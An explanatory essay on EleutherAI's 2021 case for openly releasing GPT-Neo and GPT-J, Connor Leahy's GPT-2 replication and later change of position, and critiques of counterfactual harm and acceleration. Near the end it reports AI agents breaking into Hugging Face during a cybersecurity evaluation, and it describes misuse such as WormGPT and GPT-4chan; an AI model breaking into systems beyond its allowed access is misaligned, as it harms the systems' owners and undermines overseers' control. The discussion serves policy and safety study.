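# EleutherAI's 2021 case for releasing GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and Connor Leahy's later change of position

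## What EleutherAI built and why releasing it was disputed

EleutherAI is a research group that began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to copy OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and give the copy away. Over the next two years, the group published a large collection of training text and a series of language models that anyone could download, including GPT-Neo and GPT-J. In June 2021, it argued in a short post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, that open release would help safety research more than it would do harm. Connor Leahy, one of its three founders, later started Conjecture, a company that kept its research private by default, and then campaigned to restrict the most advanced AI. EleutherAI itself continued to release models.

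### Weights and access

A language model of this kind computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. To write a paragraph, a program uses these probabilities to choose a word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the paragraph is complete. The computation depends on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the predictions fit a huge body of text. Their values after training are the model's weights. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size, which matters because larger models, trained on enough text, generally write better.

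Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, study its internals, or train it further for a new purpose without needing permission. A developer who wants to sell or share a model without giving up that control can offer it through an API (application programming interface). Users send text to the model and get text back, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and described the tradeoffs of each. A developer who offers a model through an API can watch for risky use and limit how many requests a user makes. Outside researchers can study the model only as far as the interface permits, and the first public version of GPT-3 accepted only queries. Downloadable weights allow much more thorough research, but they also make misuse hard to trace and let users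 weaken or remove safety controls such as content filters. Even with the weights, ordinary home computers cannot run the largest models. Solaiman classed GPT-Neo and GPT-J as fully open, the level at which the developer publishes the training data and other components along with the weights.

"Open release" here means publishing the weights for anyone to download. It is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies that other people already have, and this is a large part of why people argue about it.

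### GPT-2 and a student's copy

The argument started a year before EleutherAI existed, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. Researchers at the time generally shared their trained models, but in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a paper and a much smaller version, and withhold the full weights, the dataset and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to impersonate others and to produce misleading news, spam and phishing messages cheaply and in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It believed that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and allow time to discuss publication norms.

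Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, who complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to a public call to open-source GPT-2, disputed the near-universal assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

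OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps, an approach it called staged release. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Before releasing each larger version, the company looked for misuse of those already public.

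Leahy was then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, and had decided not to wait. Google was lending researchers its machine-learning chips, called TPUs, for free, and repeatedly agreed to Leahy's requests for more. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) estimates that the project took about 200 hours of work, most of it in April and May, and cost 600 to 800 euros. The final training run took around a week. Leahy announced the result on 6 June 2019, released the code and some smaller models, and said the 1.5-billion-parameter copy would go public on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason against it.

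The LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which shares its title with Leahy's own account and quotes it at length, describes the attempts to talk Leahy out of publishing. Many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps most, supported release. Three OpenAI employees, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with him for an hour, and he came away better informed but still inclined to publish. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, changed his mind.

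The argument that persuaded Leahy was that somebody will eventually build a dangerous system, even if GPT-2 was not one, and by then developers need to be in the habit of taking one another's safety concerns seriously, even mistaken ones. Publishing first helps careers and market share. If researchers who delay for safety expect to be ridiculed, or expect a rival to publish anyway, everyone has a reason to cut precautions. Publishing the copy over OpenAI's objection would have slightly strengthened that incentive. On 13 June Leahy announced that the model would stay private, though he still stood by most of the original case for release.

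This reasoning applies even if the model is harmless, as Leahy's was. In *Addendum*, published the same day, Leahy admitted to evaluating the copy badly. Test data had leaked into the training data, and the sample texts came from a version only about halfway through training. OpenAI helped measure it properly. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is effectively guessing among at each step, so lower is better.

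| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy now thought the copy less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February. In the addendum, Leahy attributed this to quirks in the training setup that would be easy to fix. They apparently weren't easy to fix, since Leahy later wrote in the notes to the code, *GPT2*, about failing to match the original's performance and not knowing why.

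Some commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust* thought the gesture was empty, and suggested that declining to release a broken model was a graceful way out of an embarrassment. Leahy replied that even a weak copy could save somebody computing power on the way to a strong one, and that publishing it would undercut the point about norms. The first reason is speculative, and the second seems right, though it makes the decision largely symbolic. Another commenter would have preferred a private email to OpenAI over a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris confirmed that the decisive conversation would not have taken place without the public announcement.

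Leahy's restraint did little to limit access to the technology. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet released a full-size model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University soon published a full-size replica of 1.5 billion parameters, with its weights, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Leahy released the Munich copy eight days later, on 13 November, by which time OpenAI's release had removed the safety objection to which he had deferred.

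OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months the company withheld the full model. It also cited a survey in which readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. The lack of evidence of misuse is limited reassurance because OpenAI had been watching public forums, which Solaiman and colleagues pointed out would not reveal what a government or a sophisticated criminal group was doing. Those nine months with GPT-2 are also weak evidence about the risks of a model a hundred times its size.

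### GPT-3 and the founding of EleutherAI

GPT-3 arrived in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, and people had disputed how long it should wait to do so, but it planned no such release for GPT-3. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3* recounted that OpenAI instead offered access through a commercial API and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company. Everyone else could send GPT-3 text and read the replies, but anyone who wanted to study the inside of such a model would have to build one or join a company that had.

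Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs from the GPT-2 project. In a retrospective written a year later, EleutherAI traced its origin to a conversation on someone else's server on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Leahy had come across a paper there that seemed to make much larger training runs feasible. On 7 July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened their own server, LibreAI, which they soon renamed EleutherAI after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty. They later said they had not expected to get very far, but had nothing better to do during the pandemic.

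Participants were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership, and almost all the work happened in channels that anyone could read. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote that the group wanted to make a model as capable as GPT-3 available for public use and scrutiny, so that its dangers would not stay hidden. Members were unusually worried about those dangers and discussed them often. EleutherAI's retrospective called alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, possibly the most important problem of our lifetime. It also reprinted a member's joke comparing AI development to a Manhattan Project in which igniting the atmosphere is the default outcome.

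### What the group released

EleutherAI's volunteers started by assembling training data, because OpenAI had not published the text it used to train GPT-3. They collected about 800 gigabytes of text from sources they had chosen, called it the Pile, and released it with a paper at the turn of 2021. Other laboratories later used it too. The Pile also contained copyrighted books and video subtitles, which drew complaints, and in 2025 EleutherAI published a successor, the Common Pile, made up of openly licensed text.

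The models followed over the next fourteen months.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | about 1/135 and 1/65 |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | about 1/29 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | about 1/9 |

The two GPT-Neo models were practice runs. The group trained them on borrowed TPUs, then left them on hard drives for months because it expected little interest in models that small. It was surprised when the magazine *Wired* ran a story and downloads passed 100,000. GPT-J was also something of a side project, which EleutherAI trained on spare TPUs with new, simpler code while waiting for better hardware. Ben Wang, who announced it to the server, said that it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of the smaller versions, and as Curie, a model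 OpenAI offered through its API.

Phang and colleagues claimed that each of these models was, on release, the largest publicly available *decoder-only English* language model. This is narrower than the common description of them as the largest open models of their day, which is nearly true. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT family, work through a text from left to right and predict what comes next. The comparison excludes models of other designs and those trained mainly on other languages. One model that fit the criteria, an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM, was public before GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Phang and colleagues set it aside because it performed far worse than much smaller models. They claimed the record among public English models of every type only for GPT-NeoX-20B.

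The group had set out to build a larger model than any of these. In January 2021 it announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, to train a copy of GPT-3 at a similar scale. Neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs, the processors most AI developers use for training, and in return EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to compress the finished model to make it cheaper to run, and publish the weights. According to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*, Leahy said the model might be ready as early as August. By July the group had code that could handle 175 billion parameters, and it blamed the delay on a worldwide GPU shortage.

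The shortage passed, but EleutherAI never released the 175-billion-parameter model. GPT-NeoX-20B was still the largest model it had made in March 2023, when it published its second retrospective, *The View from 30,000 Feet*. By then the group had incorporated as a non-profit institute. Other organisations were now releasing large models, and EleutherAI says this wider access is why it shifted from building ever-larger models to studying how models learn and behave.

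## The 2021 argument, premise by premise

By June 2021 EleutherAI had a deal for the computing power to train a copy of GPT-3, and people had told it many times that releasing such a model might be dangerous. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* was its reply. The post defends the planned copy and mentions neither GPT-Neo nor GPT-J. However, InfoQ's news report on GPT-J's release, *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*, presented the post as Leahy's justification for GPT-J.

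1. Some important safety research needs the weights of large language models, which researchers with little money cannot get. GPT-3 has existed for a year without disaster, so models of its size are safe to study.
2. Release would add little harm. The GPT-3 paper did nearly all the damage by showing that such a model was possible, and the most dangerous actors can build their own.
3. Withholding language models does not protect society from machine-written deception. People have to study the attacks and develop defences.

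Conclusion: building and releasing a GPT-3-like model does more good than harm.

EleutherAI called itself "quite certain" of this conclusion but did not estimate the benefit. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that release adds almost no harm, because if that is true, even a modest gain for research is enough to justify release.

### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its output. They record the numbers that pass between its layers, change some of them, and see how the text changes. They can't do this through an API that returns only text. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on EleutherAI's largest model, Black, Biderman, Leahy and colleagues hoped that such work would expose deceptive behaviour inside a model before it did harm. They also published partly trained copies of the model, saved every 1,000 training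 steps, so others could study how abilities develop.

Some research does need a model's weights, but that doesn't mean the weights must be public. OpenAI had worked with four outside institutions on GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues describe both a legal agreement to share the model for non-commercial research and a secure interface for sampling from it. The 2021 post doesn't discuss this kind of limited access. EleutherAI could fairly have objected that the agreements took long negotiations and that nobody would negotiate with an unknown student, the kind of researcher it most wanted to help.

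The argument also depends on EleutherAI's view that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. Its example was few-shot learning, in which a model does better at a task after seeing a few solved cases in its prompt. Black and colleagues later measured this effect using scores from 0 to 1. Five examples raised GPT-J's average score by 0.053 and GPT-NeoX-20B's by 0.060. The FairSeq models, a rival open family, gained only 0.005 at 6.7 billion parameters and 0.018 at 13 billion. The larger model gained more in each family, but GPT-J gained more than the FairSeq model twice its size, perhaps because of its training text. Researchers could evidently learn something about few-shot learning without a model as large as GPT-3.

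Such research helps with later, more dangerous systems only if its results carry over to them. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world economy) would be a scaled-up transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, with no radically new idea. Black and colleagues wrote that GPT-NeoX-20B was not itself the system anyone needed to align, but they hoped that experiments on it might generalise.

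The rest of the premise rests on the fact that GPT-3 existed and no malicious AI had taken over, which made EleutherAI confident that models of that size could not end the world. This is good evidence about takeover by the model itself. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because GPT-3's customers worked through OpenAI's API, and an uneventful year under supervision doesn't show what people would do with an unsupervised copy. It is hardly any evidence about acceleration, meaning bringing powerful AI closer in time, because if a release speeds up dangerous AI, the damage comes years later through some other model.

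Leahy's ranking of the risks helps explain why the post judges the release by the risk of AI takeover. In a July 2021 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 038*), he treated misuse as a real threat but not the biggest one. He thought AI was advancing so quickly that much more powerful systems would exist by the time bad actors had learned to use one at scale. That belief is a reason to worry a great deal about accelerating AI development, but the post never mentions acceleration.

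In *The Pile* (2021), the paper on EleutherAI's training data, Leahy and eleven co-authors accepted that the dataset could bring powerful AI closer. They argued that halting technological development is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, and that people can only solve alignment by building systems, testing them and sometimes failing. But a delay might still be worthwhile even if nobody can halt the technology. Their argument for trial and error is stronger, provided that the early failures are survivable and that safety researchers learn from them faster than everyone else learns to build powerful AI.

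### How much harm release would add

Counterfactual harm is the harm an act adds to what would have happened without it. EleutherAI argued that an open copy of GPT-3 would add very little, because more than 99% of the damage "was done the moment the paper was published". The GPT-3 paper had shown that building such a model was simple in principle. According to the scaling laws, language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power, so anyone with enough money could get the same result. The 99% figure has no calculation behind it, and it's hard to see how anyone could have calculated it in 2021, when most of the harm such models might do still lay in the future.

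Ben Cottier tested the claim behind this number in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for the think tank Rethink Priorities. EleutherAI was largely right about the richest laboratories. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but they seem to have learned from the GPT-3 paper how useful such a model would be and how predictable the gains from scale were. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, which is close to the lead of about six months that EleutherAI attributed to OpenAI. Cottier also ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up other developers.

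Meta completed the first deliberate replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3 was published, and shared the weights with researchers who applied. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class had come from a company with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes with academic or state partners. Yet he thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run one if they had the weights, because he estimated that the computing needed to run a model cost far less than the computing needed to train it.

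| Task | Estimated computing cost |
|---|---|
| Develop GPT-3, including trial runs | $49 million |
| Develop OPT-175B, including trial runs | $6 million |
| Generate text equal to 1% of Twitter's volume for a year, with downloaded weights | $160,000 |
| Generate 150 million words through OpenAI's API | $4,000 |
| Generate 150 million words in a day, with downloaded weights | $240 |

Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to spend millions of dollars training the model. A government may well be able to get such a model anyway, but release can still make it available to a great many people who otherwise couldn't get one.

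EleutherAI answered that the extra users hardly matter, because it expected the damage to be heavy-tailed, with the most dangerous 1% of actors causing more than 99% of it. Suppose that's right, and that total damage with the weights public would be 100 units. If everyone in the top 1% could have built a model anyway, release accounts for at most about one unit, caused by the other 99% of actors. But if the actors behind a tenth of the top group's damage could not have built one, release may account for nearly ten units more. So the heavy tail supports EleutherAI's answer only if the most dangerous actors also have the most computing power, which is a separate claim.

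Black and colleagues considered companies and governments that could afford to train large models "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm than a random individual. This is plausible for state propaganda, and Solaiman and colleagues also thought that state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse GPT-2. But the comparison with a random individual leaves out the people to worry about, who fall in between, such as a fraud ring with a few decent programmers and no computing cluster. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, called this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to use a piece of research but not to produce it. They noted that published weights are especially useful to people who can't pay for training.

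That description also fits the academics EleutherAI wanted to help. They needed the release because they could not build the model themselves, which is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's claim that "just about anyone can". The premises are consistent only if the useful researchers are poor and the dangerous actors are rich. The argument probably depends mostly on this assumption, but EleutherAI gave little support for it in the post. The list of rival models there doesn't support it either, since they came from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google and from large Chinese and Korean projects.

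The post also cited EleutherAI itself as support for "just about anyone". It argued that if internet volunteers could build such a model in their free time with donated computing power, almost anybody could. But the volunteers had not built one by then, and they never did. Earlier in 2021, Leahy had told VentureBeat that the task was "very, very hard" and needed smart people and "unreasonable amounts of computer hardware". Google and CoreWeave supplied that hardware to EleutherAI, but a criminal group could not expect similar donations. Leahy's GPT-2 copy also gave reason for doubt, since by his account in *Addendum* he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and still got a much worse model.

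Success would also have proved less than the post suggests, because it would have shown only what skilled people with generous sponsors can do. EleutherAI's own work also helped others follow, since later builders could start from the code and data it had published. EleutherAI had lacked such resources itself. Rethink Priorities estimates, with wide margins, that the lack of open training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months, and the lack of suitable data and tools to process it by another four weeks.

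Shevlane and Dafoe would leave "someone else will publish it soon" out of the decision, because every researcher can say it about every other. They suggest asking instead which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. Similar reasoning had persuaded Leahy to keep the GPT-2 copy private in 2019. EleutherAI could answer that by 2021 the field had made its choice, with the largest companies publishing their recipes, and that restraint by a few volunteers would change nothing. That is a serious answer about recipes, but it's less convincing about weights, which OpenAI was holding back.

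### "Photoshop for text"

The post's remaining argument concerns attacks on what EleutherAI called "our epistemic commons", roughly the shared sources and habits people use to work out what is true. EleutherAI argued that language models were only the latest tool for such attacks, and that limiting access to them was "security through obscurity". In computer security, that phrase means relying on attackers not to know how a system works instead of fixing the weakness. OpenAI had conceded something similar about GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once the company had described the model and released smaller versions, because motivated actors could replicate the rest.

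Withheld weights don't fit the phrase very well. OpenAI had published most of how GPT-3 worked and kept back the weights, which cost millions of dollars to produce, and raising an attacker's costs is an ordinary part of security. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that lessons from software carry over to AI. When someone discloses a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. Social habits are much harder to change. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can hardly stop recognising one another by voice. Detection software can also help an attacker, who can use it to filter out the articles it catches. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it, found that after filtering with its own detector, the remaining articles were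 harder to detect.

EleutherAI compared language models to "Photoshop for text", arguing that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop or restricting research on image manipulation. The comparison is partly sound, since both are general tools with mostly innocent uses and forgery is older than either. But a person has to make each Photoshop forgery, whereas a language model can generate text unattended. Matching the 150 million words that $240 buys would take 30,000 people writing 5,000 words each. The comparison is also an argument against a ban, but OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 without publishing its weights, much as Adobe sells Photoshop without publishing its source code. And nobody worries that a sufficiently good image editor will escape human control, so the comparison leaves out the risk that Leahy himself ranked highest.

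EleutherAI also accused large companies of security theatre. It said that putting a model behind a paid API cost them little and let them claim a contribution to safety, while troll farms and social media recommendation algorithms did more damage. Leahy told VentureBeat that anybody who wanted to generate extremist views would find a troll farm much cheaper. The costs above suggest that this was wrong for producing text in bulk, at least by 2022. But propagandists also need accounts that people trust and messages that persuade, which may be harder to get than large amounts of text. Solaiman and colleagues had found it difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 without a lot of human oversight.

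OpenAI did profit from the API, but a profitable product can still be a real safeguard, and the API let OpenAI see what customers were asking for and refuse them. EleutherAI has a stronger argument when it insists on countermeasures, because withholding a model gives people time to prepare but helps little if nobody uses that time.

### The limit EleutherAI set for itself

EleutherAI did not think that every model should be public. It would not release a truly unprecedented one, "say one quadrillion parameters", because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". A quadrillion is about 5,700 times GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 was about 117 times the size of GPT-2, so reaching a quadrillion would take nearly two more increases of that scale. Google's Switch-C, among the largest models of the day, had about a trillion parameters, a thousandth as many.

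The quadrillion-parameter model was only an example, and the post gives no rule for smaller models, such as one ten or a hundred times the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI admitted that it was "very unclear" if and when such models would become far more dangerous, which seems like a reason to set a lower limit, or at least to test models before release. Parameter count is also a poor measure of danger. Rethink Priorities estimates that a better balance between model size and training data, worked out in 2022, cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. A limit on size alone would not account for such progress.

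Leahy restated the limit in April 2022, while explaining why Conjecture would keep its models private by default. EleutherAI, he wrote, would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art or one that was unprecedentedly large. "Unprecedented" has to take private models into account here, because GPT-NeoX-20B was already, to its makers' knowledge, the largest dense language model that anyone had released to the public. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every word; Switch-C uses only some of them.)

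In one way this rule was much stricter, since it ruled out even a small step past the best existing model. But its limit rises with the frontier, the highest capability that exists at the time. Once a company has built a stronger model, the rule no longer forbids an open copy of the weaker one, however dangerous that copy may be. Under both this rule and the inference from GPT-3's safe first year, a private laboratory takes the risk first, and the open copy follows if nothing terrible has happened.

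Black and colleagues, writing the same month, were more careful than the 2021 post. They acknowledged that release might accelerate research that makes AI more capable. They expected the effect to be small because the most aggressive laboratories already had stronger models, and because the most important knowledge, that scaling works, was already public. They wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

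### From GPT-J to a present-day frontier model

Releasing GPT-J was easier to justify than the release EleutherAI had set out to defend. The model took about five weeks to train and performed roughly as well as one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. The full-size GPT-3 had already been in use for a year, so a takeover by GPT-J was not a realistic worry. The leading laboratories had little to learn from GPT-J. Researchers could examine its internals and experiment with it, and according to InfoQ, one of its developers said that in principle any hardware with a little over 12 gigabytes of memory could run it.

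Spammers could also run GPT-J. They could already pay OpenAI for something comparable, but no company monitored how people used GPT-J. Releasing it therefore did add users, and the best defence of the release is that those users couldn't do very much with the model. That defence doesn't depend on the 99% claim or on the claim that anyone could have built such a model.

Suppose a company today considers publishing the weights of the most capable model in existence. The research argument would apply even more strongly, since such a model is closer to the systems that worry safety researchers. But the survival argument would no longer apply, because nobody has lived for a year with a more powerful model. Recent experience is also less reassuring than experience was in 2021. In July 2026, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a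 platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

The claim of little added harm mostly fails as well. Rival laboratories do not already have something better, so they would gain from the release, and smaller groups would get for free a model they could not afford to train. Knowing that such a model is possible is much less useful than having it. Acceleration could also come from scaffolding, the software built around a model to let it plan and use tools. A contributor to the online discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* thought that releasing finished weights generally helps safety research more than capabilities research, but allowed for an exception if powerful AI is close and mainly needs the right scaffolding, because open weights would let far more people look for that scaffolding cheaply.

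The complaint about security theatre still has defenders. The programmer antirez argued in 2026 that open weights are the mildest of the AI risks, because the first serious incident will very likely happen inside a frontier laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or using it carelessly. If so, keeping the weights private would not prevent that incident, but the laboratory could still shut the model down afterwards. Nobody can do that once thousands of people have downloaded it. EleutherAI's own rule, as Leahy put it in 2022, would forbid releasing such a model.

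## Whether the releases sped up the race or helped safety research

EleutherAI's founders did not want AI to advance faster, since they feared what advanced AI might do. Their critics argued that the releases and the community around them still brought powerful AI closer. The word "accelerationist" muddles arguments about EleutherAI because it can mean someone who wants faster progress or someone who contributes to it unintentionally.

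*How harmful are improvements in AI?*, by Hobbhahn and Räuker, compared several attitudes to AI development and found none clearly superior. In the discussion that followed, a member of EleutherAI restated the group's case that its models were too far behind the frontier to contribute much towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), and that alignment research might well need these models. The reply was that anything that helps a researcher who cares about alignment also helps one who doesn't, so the result could be "accidental acceleration".

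*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the familiar excuse that others will do the same work soon, and argues that people should need much stronger evidence than they usually ask for before speeding up AGI. This is a good objection to publishing a new discovery. It is a weaker objection to releasing a less capable copy of something the leading laboratories already have, unless the copy helps somebody else catch up.

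### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023 anonymous authors published a long critique of Conjecture on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Its most serious charge about Leahy's time at EleutherAI was that he had helped to create Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active on EleutherAI's Discord server and, as the critics understood it, recruited much of his first team there. The company later raised $100 million and published most of its work openly. In February 2023 Mostaque said that EleutherAI had split in two, with the capabilities people at Stability and the alignment people at Conjecture.

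Stability in turn supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and for a time employed some of its key staff. Mostaque also sat with Leahy on the board of the new non-profit. EleutherAI lists Stable Diffusion among the projects its members seeded or contributed to.

The critics admitted that, to their knowledge, Stability had not advanced the underlying algorithms much. It did add a rich company to the field and draw a great deal of attention to generative AI. That attention matters to the race because Cottier, in a study of GPT-3-like models, ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up other developers. But Stability did not need GPT-J's weights to recruit people from EleutherAI's community, so keeping the model private might have had much the same result if the community's server had been just as busy.

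The critics also thought that EleutherAI's sponsors cared mainly about capabilities. CoreWeave supplied the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B and, they said, then used EleutherAI's models to sell a text-generation service called GooseAI. The critics guessed that EleutherAI had diverted effort from safety because it wanted to please its sponsors. They called it an "unforced error" that EleutherAI had not at least staged its releases, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first.

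EleutherAI (2022) announced that it was delaying the public download of GPT-NeoX-20B by seven days to thank the donors of its computing power. Meanwhile, The Decoder reported that anyone interested could already try the model on GooseAI. A week of vetted access would probably have revealed little about a model of this size, but it would have delayed the download no longer than EleutherAI already did, and it would have set a precedent for larger models.

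The critics saw little meaningful alignment research from EleutherAI during Leahy's tenure and classed most of the group's papers as capabilities research. Looking back after its second year, EleutherAI counted 28 papers, dozens of models and 10 codebases from the previous 18 months, but that total doesn't separate safety from capabilities work. In October 2022, Phang and colleagues cited blog posts and a reading group on alignment, but still described the group's interpretability research as unpublished. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, had turned EleutherAI down because the work seemed to the fund to be mostly capabilities research, though it offered to consider alignment projects by some of the same people. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, later recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research.

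Several people, including Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Later events supported the warning. By 2022 Leahy was complaining that groups which had split off from EleutherAI believed in releasing everything, and that what they were making was not a good idea.

The critics found Leahy's arguments for release "plausible", acknowledged disagreement about open models near the frontier, and conceded that GPT-J had made some valuable safety research possible. They also thought that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

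Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. It objected that the critics had presented a debatable judgement about small open models as rash. It also said they were blaming the wrong people for acceleration, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence by choice and were not forced to by investors or the market. Conjecture concluded that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban. Its point about relative blame is fair, and the critics largely agreed with it. But its reply doesn't mention the charge about Stability AI.

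### What researchers did with the weights

Leahy and the critics cited the same example of useful research, a method for finding and changing facts inside a model. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it predicted "Seattle". They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they put back pieces of the original activity one at a time to see which restored the answer. The pieces that did were mostly in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject. The researchers then changed the weights there so that the model placed the Space Needle somewhere else.

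This work needed a model's weights, though not necessarily EleutherAI's. The team did much of it on GPT-2 and used GPT-J to check the method on a larger model. EleutherAI's models mattered more to the sequel, in which the team changed 10,000 facts at once in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. The edited GPT-J gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one about 99% of the time, and about 89% of the time when the prompt was reworded. The edits also damaged some related facts that should have stayed the same, lowering the model's accuracy on them from roughly 83% to about 74%.

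Peter Hase and colleagues later used GPT-J to question part of the explanation. They found that the layers where tracing located a fact barely predicted which layers were best to edit. So an edit can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, which safety researchers would want to know before relying on such methods. Outsiders could discover this because they had the same model.

To measure how much text language models memorise, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues needed both the models and their training data. They tested EleutherAI's family of models at four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the openings of passages from the Pile, the training dataset, and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared many times in the training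 data. The researchers estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

To check whether the larger models were simply better at guessing predictable text, the team gave the same test to GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed about 40%. The sample contained an unusually large share of repeated text, so neither figure describes the Pile as a whole. The comparison was possible only because EleutherAI's training data was public.

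These are good studies, and the one on memorisation bears directly on privacy and copyright, but they fall short of what EleutherAI hoped for. In the discussion under Hobbhahn and Räuker's essay, an EleutherAI member described the best outcome as a new alignment technique, found with the group's models, that still works on superhuman AI. Nobody has shown that fact editing, or anything else done with GPT-J, would do so. EleutherAI's 2021 premise that the releases would help research has held up for interpretability and the science of language models, but it remains unproven that they will help people survive AGI.

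### Misuse and help for other developers

Some people misused GPT-J. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained it further on several years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and called the result GPT-4chan. He then let it post thousands of messages on the board without telling its users. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled it, but copies stayed online.

The following summer the email security company SlashNext reported that a seller on a crime forum was advertising WormGPT, a chatbot without safety restrictions that was apparently built on GPT-J. SlashNext tested it by requesting an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. The test didn't establish how much money anyone stole with the tool, or whether the thieves would otherwise have written worse emails. By 2025 researchers at Cato Networks had found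 newer services under the WormGPT name that ran on Grok and Mixtral, so such services no longer needed GPT-J. Grok was a commercial model that its maker served from its own machines, so offering a model only through an API doesn't stop all misuse either.

Acceleration is harder to observe than misuse. Cottier's best guess was that published weights had done little to speed up the development of newer and better models, because the leading developers were already ahead. He was 90% confident that publishing training code for an older kind of model, as EleutherAI did, would speed up the leaders' later releases by no more than a month. He expected open access to OPT-175B and BLOOM, two much larger models, to bring forward progress on practical tasks by about half a month and to at least double the amount of relevant research. These are one analyst's judgements, but he had studied the cases closely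 and was not enthusiastic about openness.

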